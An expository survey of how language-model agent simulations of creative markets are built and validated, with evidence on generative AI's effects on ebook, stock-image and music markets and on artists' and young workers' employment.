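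Agents that act over many periods need additional components. In *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated households decide each period how much to work and spend, given their income, savings, prices, unemployment and interest rates. The program stores summaries of past events and a running score of each household's economic mood. A written formula then adjusts some of the language model's answers. When a household's confidence is low, its willingness to work, $p_w$, becomes $\sigma(p_w - \theta\,\mathrm{ESI})$, where ESI is the mood score and $\theta$ sets its weight. If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function and the mood is neutral, an answer of 0 becomes 0.5 and an answer of 1 becomes 0.73. A household then has an even chance of working even if the language model's answer was 0, so written rules can still strongly affect households' behavior.

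Even the parsing step contains a rule. If the program treats every unreadable reply as "buys nothing", formatting errors will look like weak demand.

The main drawback of using a language model is that nobody can inspect its decision rule. If a modeller writes a rule that an illustrator cuts her price by 5% after a poor month, anyone can read it and change the figure to 10%. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and no setting changes only the buyers' sensitivity to price. The model can generate a reason for each choice, but that reason may not be what produced the choice.

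*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by using language models only for institutions, such as AI companies, funders and regulators. The 51 groups of consumers follow written rules. The simulation can also run the institutions on written rules to show which results depend on the language model.

### Plausible agents and valid models

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact and represent human behaviour. Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable or noting that the results resembled a familiar social pattern. In 22, subjective checks were the only main form of validation. Some researchers asked a language model to judge the agents.

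Twelve studies did use human data as a main check, but often checked the wrong thing. Several simulated social media to test the effects of a platform's algorithm, then validated the model by comparing the wording of simulated and real posts. But the algorithm's effect depends on when users react to one another, and matching the wording does little to show that the model gets this timing right. Similarly, a simulated buyer might write a convincing review of an illustration and still be willing to pay twice what a real buyer would.

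Most of the studies also used a single run, and Larooij and Törnberg found none with an adequate sensitivity analysis. They attribute this partly to the cost of running language models. Their search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't show how common these faults are now.

### The same persona in a different format

Ye, Cao and colleagues did run such an analysis in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

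Every persona described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed only the format, using a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four language models. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The same switch changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

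The team's October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also measured how the effect changed when agents played each other instead of opponents with fixed strategies.

| Language model | Largest gap in cooperation between any two formats (points) | Change in the paragraph-to-list effect when agents play each other (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
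| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | −8.8 |

Changing the prompt's format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points against fixed opponents and by 75 points when agents played each other. A modeller who tested one buyer or seller at a time could therefore badly underestimate how much format affects a market. Developers have since released newer versions of these language models, which may be more or less sensitive to format.

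A model that is sensitive to how personas are worded in one task also may not be in another. The researchers simulated a social network of 100 agents and measured how much agents interacted with those who shared their views, on a scale where 1 means they interacted with nobody else. Rewriting the personas changed this measure by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 but by only 0.002 with Claude Haiku, the most sensitive model in the game.

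The two rounds of experiments also differed in which network settings mattered. With GPT-5.2, the number of posts shown to each agent had a significant effect in May, but the probability that an agent was active did not. The October results were the reverse. The researchers may have tested different values of these settings in each round, and they did not adjust the May results for the number of comparisons, so an audit needs repeating too.

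### How much testing a claim needs

Ye and colleagues organise their audits by three levels of design, and separately test how the program presents the same facts to the language model. In the illustration market, these tests might be:

| What to test | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Agent | Use another language model, or give buyers a longer memory |
| Interaction | Change who acts first, or how many works buyers see |
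| System | Change the number of sellers or the mix of buyers |
| Presentation | Reword the persona, or list the same facts in another order |

One proposed rule is that stronger claims need stronger audits. A modeller who only wants to suggest a possibility should at least show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or language model. To claim that cheap AI causes illustrators to leave the market because buyers can't find their work, she should also vary the personas, memory, order of events, market structure and measure of success. A claim about what a tax would do needs the strictest audit, because people may act on that claim.

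The audit also separates changes that should affect the results from those that shouldn't. If illustrators do worse when the market has more sellers, that helps define where the finding applies, but if they do worse because the buyers' personas are written in bullet points, the finding depends on how someone wrote the program.

A result can pass all these tests and still be wrong. DeepSeek's agents hardly reacted to the change from a paragraph to a list, but that doesn't show that they cooperate as often as people do.

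### Errors that stable results can hide

Language-model agents often differ too little from one another. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite a 2024 comparison of simulated respondents with real ones from an American political survey. Simulated respondents with the same profile varied much less than real ones did. In the simulated data, 48% of the estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their answers differed significantly from those in the real data, and about a third of that 48% had the opposite sign.

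If simulated consumers' tastes vary too little, human creators could lose all their buyers in the simulation even if the average taste is correct. In the earlier purchase example, tastes run from 0 to 3, and 14% of consumers buy human work once AI arrives. Simulated tastes might have the same average, 1.5, but run only from 1 to 2. Then 31% of consumers buy AI work and none buy from human creators, because the simulation leaves out the keen buyers who would have bought human work.

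The language model's training data may also include the outcome being simulated. Larooij and Törnberg warn that agents may reproduce historical events from that data while the modeller believes the simulation is generating them. An agent asked to behave like an art buyer in 2023 may draw on articles about what happened to illustrators in 2024. Tigre and Souto collect results consistent with this concern. In one 2025 study, simulated answers came within about 4 percentage points of the real result on a frequently polled question but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Questions about a market that AI has not yet transformed are more like the new questions.

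Answers can also leak in through the persona. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes a study that removed inputs closely related to the answer and measured how much performance changed. For the H&M customers, the equivalent would be to leave the price they usually pay out of their personas.

Switching to a new version of the language model can also change every simulated buyer at once. Tigre and Souto report that GPT-3.5 valued a projector built into a laptop at about three times what people would pay, while GPT-4o's estimates were close to people's own. If a modeller used GPT-3.5 to simulate the market without AI and GPT-4o to simulate the market with it, the simulated effect of AI would include the difference between the two versions. Saving every reply lets a modeller repeat an old run, but not test a new scenario on the old version once the company has withdrawn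 it.

Finally, agents that are fairly accurate individually can still produce an inaccurate market. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which someone else's early like or dislike influenced agents in the same direction as it does people, but more strongly. On a platform that ranks works by popularity, that error would compound. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) conclude that language-model agents are useful in games and for exploring ideas, but that current methods don't support precise forecasts. They leave open whether better models could change that.

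### Simulated buyers against real ones

Some recent comparisons with real buyers are more encouraging. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) simulates a shop in which language models look at pictures of the shelves and pick out eye-catching products. A seeded random draw then decides whether each shopper buys, using a scale calibrated beforehand. Lee tested the system on eleven public datasets from six countries, using purchases that the simulated shoppers had not seen. The simulated shoppers' response to prices fell within the range measured in field studies, and three different language models gave similar results.

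The mix of products the simulated shoppers bought differed from the real mix by 0.017 to 0.018, on a measure where 0 means identical. Real households' purchases drifted by 0.012. If that drift compares the same households' earlier and later purchases, copying their old receipts would have predicted the mix better than the simulation did. The simulated shoppers also started with real households' usual products and typical basket sizes, which makes the mix easier to match. Their response to prices is the more useful result, since old receipts can't show what happens at a price the shop has never charged. Lee both developed and tested the system, so an independent test would be valuable.

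A Korean test was less favourable. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gave about 8,000 personas to each of two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, and asked which digital and AI services they used. The answers differed from a national survey by an average of 18.3 and 15.1 percentage points, respectively. Correcting them with 30% of the real survey cut the errors to 4.9 and 4.4 points, but using that 30% alone gave an error of only 3.6 points. The simulated panel helped mainly when there were fewer than about 250 to 860 real answers, and then by at most 2.3 points.

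Language models can also match people's answers on average while getting individuals wrong. Tigre and Souto examined Twin-2K-500, a dataset that pairs real people with language-model "digital twins". In the pricing tests they found no failure for the sample as a whole, but the twins were not reliable enough for particular groups of customers or for behavioural tasks. In an earlier study of twins built from at least 500 answers per person, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was only 0.20. A panel of twins might therefore be good enough for a shop choosing one price for everyone, but not for an illustrator deciding which customers would pay extra for handmade work.

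### Checking people and the economy together

Tests of simulated workers are harder to find. The closest is in *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which checks simulated households against both individual records and national statistics. The households are neural networks trained on an American spending survey, not language models, but the same checks would work for either.

The researchers trained the networks on interviews from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on interviews from 2020 to 2024. The simulated and real distributions overlapped by 94.9% for household spending and 78.0% for working hours. The networks appear to have predicted individual households less well. Each prediction starts from the household's existing spending or working hours, so it can be close to the real value without predicting any change. The reported errors imply that the networks explained only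 about 22% of the variation in spending changes and 11% of the variation in changes in hours.

The networks were especially poor at predicting who would not work. In the survey, 24.1% of people reported zero hours, but the networks predicted zero or fewer for only 7.0%. A model with this fault would be a bad choice for estimating how many people AI puts out of work, even if it matched total spending well.

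Mi and colleagues then put the households into a model of the whole economy. They started the model in 2014 and set its parameters using data up to 2019. From 2020 to 2024, its typical error for the level of output was about 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for an established economic model. The two models were about equally accurate for yearly output growth, and neither predicted the 2020 contraction. When they imposed an 8% cut in working hours for that year, output fell and then grew by 5.2% in 2021, close to the real 6.1%, but spending grew by only 3.1%, compared with 8.5% in reality.

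They also let a language model use the simulated economy to choose tax policies. In a scenario with an epidemic in 2020, simulated GDP in 2025 was 10.29% higher than when the language model chose policies without the simulation. This is weak evidence that the policies would work, because they used the same simulation to help choose the policies and to evaluate them.

### A test sequence for a simulated consumer panel

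*RealCompanion* (2026) notes that recent audits of simulated panels all conclude by recommending the use of real responses. Collecting those costs money, so a modeller should start with tests that don't need them. The sequence of tests below adapts the thresholds of Tigre and Souto, which are working defaults.

1. Write down the question, the groups of buyers that matter and the largest acceptable error. "What share of magazine designers would buy an AI picture at 1.10?" is specific enough to test.

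2. Compare the personas with the real customers. If some groups are too small, the modeller can give their members more weight, but this leaves less information. With weights $w_i$, the panel is worth only $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ equally weighted personas. If 100 of 1,000 personas are freelancers but half of real customers are, the panel is worth about 360. Above 10% of the original number is adequate, and below 1% the modeller should stop.

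3. Change the format and wording of the personas, the order of the products and the seed. Count the unreadable replies in each version. If the answer moves by more than the acceptable error, the panel has failed.

4. Repeat the test with at least two other language models, and compare how they rank the groups of buyers. A rank correlation below 0.5 between any two is a reason to stop, and one above 0.8 is a reason to continue. Agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right, since the language models may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

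5. Collect answers from real customers and keep them out of the prompts. In each group, calculate how much the real answer rises when the simulated answer rises by one unit. This slope should be between 0.5 and 1.5. Compare the averages and the spread too, because a panel that overstates every buyer's price by 0.50 can still have a perfect slope of 1. Keep a record of everyone invited, including those who didn't reply. In Tigre and Souto's simulations, when people's decision to reply depended on the answers they would have given, the corrected estimate's 95% interval almost never contained the true value.

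6. Test a change, preferably with a product that appeared after the language model's training ended. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) checks whether simulated purchases fall as prices rise, which is a sensible minimum, but a language model could pass by repeating a textbook. The size of the fall needs checking too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes research that distinguishes getting the direction of an effect right from getting its size right.

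7. Compare the panel with cheaper methods, including the real answers on their own, last year's purchases and a simple written rule. If it predicts no better than they do, use one of them.

8. Put the buyers into the full market, let them affect one another, and repeat step 3. If the language model changes at any point, start again from step 3.

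## What has been observed in real markets since generative AI arrived?

Researchers now have records from several markets that AI has entered, so they can measure some of its effects instead of simulating them. People buy AI work even when it is labeled as AI. In self-published books and stock images, AI has increased the number of works much faster than sales, and the average work made without AI now sells less. AI's effect on creators' total earnings and on jobs is much less clear.

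### Self-published books

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published genre-fiction ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. The table covers each book's launch, meaning any pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale.

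| Text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. But these books' share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. A few did very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 in its first year.

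The main evidence of market dilution comes from the books with no AI text. Their launch revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases, so the drop in the overall average wasn't caused only by poorly selling AI books joining the market.

The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. AI text appeared latest in that genre and was least common there, so Chakrabarty and colleagues think a general slump in the book market is unlikely to explain the falls elsewhere. This inference is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one genre, which may have grown for other reasons. Revenue per book also rose for all three groups in 2024 before it fell, even though AI books were already spreading that year.

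In the genres and months with the fewest AI releases, books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places, compared with 63% where AI releases were most common. This result is weaker than it looks. Some of the difference is arithmetic, because each AI book in the top 25 leaves one fewer place for human books. Human authors could also lose places in a growing market and still sell as many copies as before.

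The revenue figures are also approximate. Chakrabarty and colleagues multiply units by price, but their sales data don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service.

### Did the catalogue really grow 38-fold?

The same study reports that the catalogue of released books grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. The catalogue figure overstates the growth in publishing, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The catalogue in the first quarter is therefore just that quarter's releases, and after 13 quarters it would be 13 times as large even if the rate of publishing had stayed the same. Dividing 38.3 by 13 gives 2.9, so quarterly releases averaged about three times the number in the first quarter.

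The revenue comparison has a similar problem. The number of titles selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by 54%. But books usually sell best when they are new, and the sample gets older over time.

In an invented example, 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. In the first quarter, the sample has 100 books earning $10,000. In the thirteenth, it has 1,300 books earning $34,000. Revenue per title has fallen from $100 to about $26, although nothing about the market has changed.

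The launch figures avoid this problem because they cover the same length of time for every book. The fall in seven of eight genres is therefore much better evidence of dilution than the 38-fold growth.

Books without AI text also added to the competition. If nearly all the first quarter's releases were free of AI text, the sample's proportions imply that quarterly releases of such books averaged nearly twice the first quarter's total over the next 12 quarters. Some of the fall in revenue per book may therefore come from competition among human authors.

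### AI that nobody discloses

Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to it but doesn't pass the disclosures on to buyers, so researchers have to rely on detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared several detectors and found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran Pangram on previews of 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of them from before ChatGPT, and it detected almost no AI writing. This is further evidence that Pangram does not often mistake human writing for AI, since it would otherwise have flagged many of these books.

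Even a very accurate detector can misclassify a long book, however. Chakrabarty and colleagues count a novel as free of AI text only if Pangram flags none of its passages. They report a false-positive rate of 0.04%. If a novel had 300 passages and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{300} \approx 11\%.$$

Some novels written entirely by humans are therefore probably in the "light" group. Hardly any would be in the "substantial" group by mistake, because that would take more than 75 false alarms.

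AI text that the detector misses could bias the main result. If undetected AI books became more common in the group "without AI text", they would lower its average revenue even if no human author earned less. But the effect is likely to be small. If a tenth of the group were undetected AI books earning half as much as the rest, the average would fall by about 5%.

A text detector also can't find AI use in a plot outline or a cover, so an author who plans a novel with a chatbot but writes every sentence herself counts as not using AI.

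### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel studied the effect on readers as well as authors. They estimate that monthly ebook releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They checked 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books from 30 categories and found that AI's share of new releases rose from about zero in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025.

This is much higher than the share in the genre-fiction study, for at least two reasons. Reimers and Waldfogel included non-fiction such as travel guides, where AI is especially common. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that had hardly sold, and many AI books hardly sell.

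Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's use by how many readers rate it, adjusted for how long it has been on sale. AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human ones in the same category and month. Among books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large, so most of it arises because authors whose books were less popular anyway are more likely to use AI.

This finding strengthens the evidence of dilution. If less successful authors are the ones adopting AI, their departure from the group without AI text should have raised that group's average revenue per book, but it fell in most genres.

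To estimate readers' gains, Reimers and Waldfogel use a *nested logit* model, in which consumer surplus is proportional to

$$\ln\!\left[1+\Big(\sum_j e^{\delta_j/(1-\sigma)}\Big)^{1-\sigma}\right].$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the appeal of book $j$, which they infer from its ratings, and $\sigma$ measures how closely books substitute for one another. They calculate the surplus from each year's releases with and without the AI books. The AI books raised the surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. With other plausible values of $\sigma$, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%.

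Every book adds a positive amount to the sum, so removing the AI books has to lower the surplus. Only the size of the gain is therefore informative. The formula has no penalty for clutter like the one in Zhang and Zhang's model, so it can't show whether AI books make good books harder to find. The comparison also assumes that the same human books would have come out without AI.

The estimates have changed a great deal between versions. In January 2026, before using a detector, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. NBER's May summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), puts the gain at about 5%, or 10% at the highest rate of releases. These calculations compare different situations, so they needn't agree, but they show how much the estimate depends on the comparison. The abstract of the retitled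 version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls the gain modest and gives no percentage.

Reimers and Waldfogel also find that authors who were publishing before language models arrived have released more books since, while their output without AI has stayed stable. This is consistent with the evidence of falling revenue per book, because an author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each.

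### Stock images

The evidence on images comes from a better comparison. In December 2022, a large stock-image platform announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The platform continued to ban AI images in "editorial" content, which includes pictures of real brands.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a market. Of these, 395 were brand names, where the ban applied. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, uses the change in the branded markets to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without AI:

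$$\text{effect} = \left(\bar Y^{\text{allowed}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{allowed}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar Y^{\text{banned}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{banned}}_{\text{before}}\right).$$

$\bar Y$ is the average outcome, such as the logarithm of monthly sales. If sales rose by 5% in the branded markets for reasons unrelated to AI, the method removes a similar rise from the other markets. The table converts the 2025 estimates from logarithms to percentages and compares them with revised estimates from Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

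| Outcome | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, the market grows while sales of images made without AI fall by around 30%, which is strong evidence of substitution. Labels didn't stop buyers from choosing AI images. The platform charges the same for every image, so lower prices don't explain the shift.

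The growth in total sales is less certain than the fall in sales of images made without AI. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but usually not when, so in the 2025 version they assumed that each sale happened in the month the image was published. When they spread the sales over later months instead, the estimated growth in total sales dropped from 48% to 13%, while the estimated fall for images made without AI only moved from 32% to 34%. Some of the growth could also have come from competing platforms.

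The results for variety and quality have changed more between versions. Goldberg and Lam used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar lists. In 2025 they found that AI increased the variety of new images, while images made without AI became less varied. In the 2026 version, they find that AI images are heavily concentrated among a few types, which may limit their value, and that artists working without AI have moved into niches.

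Quality here means the probability of a sale, as predicted by a model trained on images from before the policy. The 2025 estimate was that quality rose by about 1%. Using new measures, Goldberg estimates that it rose by 10% overall and by 2% for images made without AI, and suggests that weaker artists left. A measure based on past sales may miss what is new about an image, whether or not buyers like it.

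### When the comparison markets change too

This method is accurate only if AI does not affect the branded markets. Suppose artists make 100 non-AI images in each type of market, then move ten of them from the open markets to the branded ones to avoid competing with AI. Output falls to 90 in the open markets and rises to 110 in the branded ones. The method gives an estimated loss of 20 images, although the artists are making as many as before. If artists instead leave the platform, output falls in both types of market and the method understates the loss.

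Goldberg and Lam tested for such spillovers by giving more weight to branded markets whose images looked least like those in the open markets. This reduced the estimated fall in new images made without AI from 20% to 13%. When they matched markets by size and past sales, the estimate was 30%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

The branded markets also differed from the others before the policy, with 82% of their new images selling, compared with 24% elsewhere. The two types of market followed similar trends before the announcement, which supports the comparison, but a change in demand for news pictures could still affect one much more than the other.

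The timing raises another doubt. Output without AI had already fallen by about 14% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, so competition from AI images allowed under the policy can't have caused that early fall. Goldberg and Lam think artists left in anticipation, but they found no discussion of this on the artists' forums.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found a similar decline on Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art. After the launch of a major AI image generator, illustrators who didn't adopt AI as their main tool uploaded significantly less. Comic artists were less affected, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of keeping a consistent style from one panel to the next.

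Illustrators of characters that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than other illustrators did, so a general loss of interest in the site is a less likely explanation. The study measured uploads rather than sales, so it can't show how much income the illustrators lost.

### Music

The evidence on disclosure in music comes from experiments rather than sales data. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement played pop and electronic dance songs to listeners in 2024. Some songs were human-made and others AI-generated, and only some listeners learned which were which. On average, listeners were more likely to want to hear the AI songs again. Disclosure reduced both that desire and the amount they would pay to listen, mainly among pop fans.

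An earlier experiment that year, using only electronic dance music, found no penalty for disclosure, so the effect may depend on genre. An experiment that draws attention to a label may also exaggerate the label's influence on someone listening to a playlist at work.

Streaming can also dilute musicians' income even if they lose no listeners. Friedrichsen and colleagues explain that streaming services divide a pool of money according to each artist's share of streams. Suppose human musicians have 100 million streams and share $400,000. If AI songs add another 25 million streams and the pool doesn't grow, the humans receive $320,000 for the same number of streams.

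### Market dilution in court

These studies matter to lawsuits over training AI on copyrighted work. American courts consider four factors in deciding whether copying is *fair use*, which is legal without permission. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Chhabria wrote that market dilution could decide such a case. But the writers suing Meta had not provided evidence of it, and Meta won on fair use.

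Chakrabarty and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Their results suggest that AI books compete with human ones and that revenue per human book fell as AI books spread, but they acknowledge that their comparisons are observational. The image study is better designed to show cause and effect, but it covers a different kind of work.

A court might also need to know how much of the harm comes from training on copyrighted books, since competition by itself isn't infringement. If an AI trained only on out-of-copyright books and licensed text could have flooded the market as much, the copying would have caused little of the damage. None of the sales studies makes this comparison. The 2025 experiment in which readers preferred fine-tuned AI prose suggests that the training data can matter, but it didn't measure sales.

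Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for a link in the text by measuring how much of each book consists of phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a large sample of the internet. These phrases made up an average of 45.0% of the 50 highest-earning books with substantial AI text and 37.7% of the 50 highest-earning books with none. The average for award-winning fiction was 19.1%. The measure can't show that an AI copied a particular book, and the high figure for human bestsellers suggests that popular genre fiction shares many phrases even without AI.

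### Income per work and total income

Creators can earn less per work without earning less overall. An author who used to publish two books a year and earn $4,000 from each, and who now publishes three and earns $3,000 from each, makes $9,000 a year instead of $8,000, though she may have worked much harder. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report human authors' total earnings, so their findings don't show whether those authors now earn less overall.

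In the 2026 image estimates, sales of work made without AI fell by 28%, the number of images by 15% and the number of active artists by 29%. By a rough calculation, sales per image fell by about 15% ($0.72/0.85 \approx 0.85$), but sales per remaining artist hardly changed ($0.72/0.71 \approx 1.01$).

On these figures, most of the loss fell on artists who left the group, while those who stayed either began producing more images each or had always produced more. Some who left may have started using AI and could now be earning more. A study that followed only the remaining artists would miss most of the change.

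Surveys of workers can capture income from all sources. Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* uses them to compare artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. The data cover 2017 to 2024, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026).

In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis reports no clear fall in earnings in the occupations more exposed to generative AI. The results for employment vary with the method, and some suggest weaker growth. Hours changed more clearly than earnings, which may mean that artists spend more time revising and experimenting. If they work longer for the same pay, their hourly earnings have fallen.

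This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay by 2024. But the exposure measure rates occupations by what language models can do, so illustrators could count as less exposed even if image generators were taking their work. Average earnings can also hold up because the lowest earners have left, as may happen in Yao and colleagues' model.

### Young workers

Evidence from the wider labour market is also mixed. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

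The two French results are compatible, because changes in hiring take time to affect headcount. If a firm normally replaces a tenth of its staff each year and cuts hiring by a fifth, its headcount falls by only 2% in the first year. A fall in hiring would therefore affect people looking for a first job well before it had much effect on total employment.

A Statistics Canada study, reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. It also found that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which a weaker economy could explain. AI may still be reducing opportunities for young people in some occupations, but a fall in youth hiring since ChatGPT's release isn't enough to show this.

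## How can a simulation be tested against market data?

Modellers can test simulations of creative markets against the sales records for books and images. The basic test is to predict figures that were not used to build the model, then check whether the predictions are more accurate than those of a much simpler method.

### Predicting data the model has not seen

The modeller first has to define each quantity the same way in the simulation and in the data. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, for instance, AI books have 16.1% of launch sales if books with more than 10% AI text count as AI books, 12.1% at the usual cutoff of 25%, and 7.9% at 50%. A simulation in which every book is either all human or all AI has no exact counterpart to any of these figures.

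She then fits the model to an early period, fixes every rule and parameter, and predicts a later one. Suppose monthly sales of human illustrations fell steadily from 100 to 82 over 18 months, and she predicts sales six months later. A forecast of no change gives 82, a trend line gives 76, and her simulation gives 74. Sales turn out to be 79. The simulation correctly predicted a fall, but its error was 5 and each rival's was 3. A common score is

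$$\text{improvement} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the simulation}}{\text{error of the rival}},$$

which here is 1 − 5/3, or −67%. One forecast could be unlucky, so she should repeat the test from many starting dates.

Many modellers have not set data aside for testing. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion*, reviewed 43 models of how new products and practices spread. Several of the modellers, including those who built a series of models of farmers in Chile, Uganda and Thailand, checked their model against the same data they had used to calibrate it. A modeller who repeatedly adjusts a rule after seeing the test results and then tests again gradually makes the same mistake, because she is in effect fitting the model to the test data.

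The natural benchmark for a simulation of how AI spreads among sellers is the *Bass model*, a standard marketing formula in which a person's chance of adopting a product rises linearly with the number who already have. It needs only total sales or adoption figures. But Zhang and Vorobeychik report a criticism that it needs plenty of data from around the point where adoption speeds up, and by then a forecast is less useful. An agent-based model that predicted the speed-up from earlier data would therefore have an advantage.

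The modeller can also hold back a market instead of a period. She might fit the model to large image markets and predict small ones, or fit it to the market for romance novels and predict the market for science fiction. This tests whether the model works outside the market it was fitted to, which a forecast for the same market can't show.

### Why several patterns are harder to match than one

A model can match one figure for the wrong reason, because its faults can cancel out. To make human sales fall by 28%, a modeller could make AI pictures very good, very cheap or very prominent in the rankings. These choices have different effects on total sales, the number of artists and the chance that a given picture sells, so requiring the same settings to match all of these figures rules out many wrong models. If a wrong model had a 20% chance of matching each of three unrelated patterns, it would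 match all three less than 1% of the time. Patterns that nearly always move together, such as the number of artists and the number of pictures, rule out far fewer wrong models.

Goldberg and Lam use this logic to interpret their stock-image results. In their theory, AI's effect on a market depends on the AI's cost and quality. Total sales rose, so AI had not crowded the market so badly that buyers left. Average quality also rose, so the market didn't grow only because AI added variety at lower quality. But the proportion of new images that sold fell, which rules out the case where AI is so good that every remaining seller finds it easier to sell. Together, the three results leave only the case of a growing market with fiercer competition, which no single result could have established.

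### Reproducing a natural experiment

The image platform's policy, which admitted AI images to some markets and banned them from others, allows a more demanding test. The modeller builds the policy into the simulation and analyses the output exactly as the researchers analysed the real data:

1. Simulate 1,841 keyword markets and ban AI from the 395 branded ones. Give every image the same price, as the platform does.
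2. Announce the policy in one month and admit AI images six months later.
3. Record only what the researchers could see. The program should therefore hide the date of each sale and assign it to the month of publication.
4. Apply the researchers' estimator to these records.
5. Repeat with many seeds, and check whether the real estimates fall within the range of simulated ones.

The estimator is a regression for each market $m$ and month $t$:

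$$Y_{mt} = \beta_1\,(\text{Early}_t \times \text{Open}_m) + \beta_2\,(\text{Late}_t \times \text{Open}_m) + a_m + b_t + \varepsilon_{mt}.$$

$Y_{mt}$ is an outcome such as $\ln(\text{sales}+1)$. Open is 1 for markets that admit AI, Early is 1 in the six months after the announcement, and Late is 1 after that. The term $a_m$ removes lasting differences between markets, $b_t$ removes changes common to all of them, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is what remains unexplained. The main result, $\beta_2$, was −0.379 (standard error 0.058) for sales of images made without AI, so a simulation should produce a fall of roughly 23% to 39% in those sales.

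Simulated data should be analysed with the same estimator as the market data, because the estimator can distort the results. Goldberg and Lam found that sales of non-AI images fell by about 38% in larger markets and 23% in smaller ones, even though the total number of new images grew more in the smaller ones. Their estimator adds 1 to sales before taking the logarithm, which shrinks changes in small numbers. If a market with two sales a month loses 38% of them, $\ln(\text{sales}+1)$ falls from $\ln 3$ to $\ln 2.24$, which looks like a loss of 25%. The true losses in the two kinds of market could therefore be about the same, and human artists in niche markets no safer. Analysing a simulation with equal losses in the same way would show how much of the gap the formula creates.

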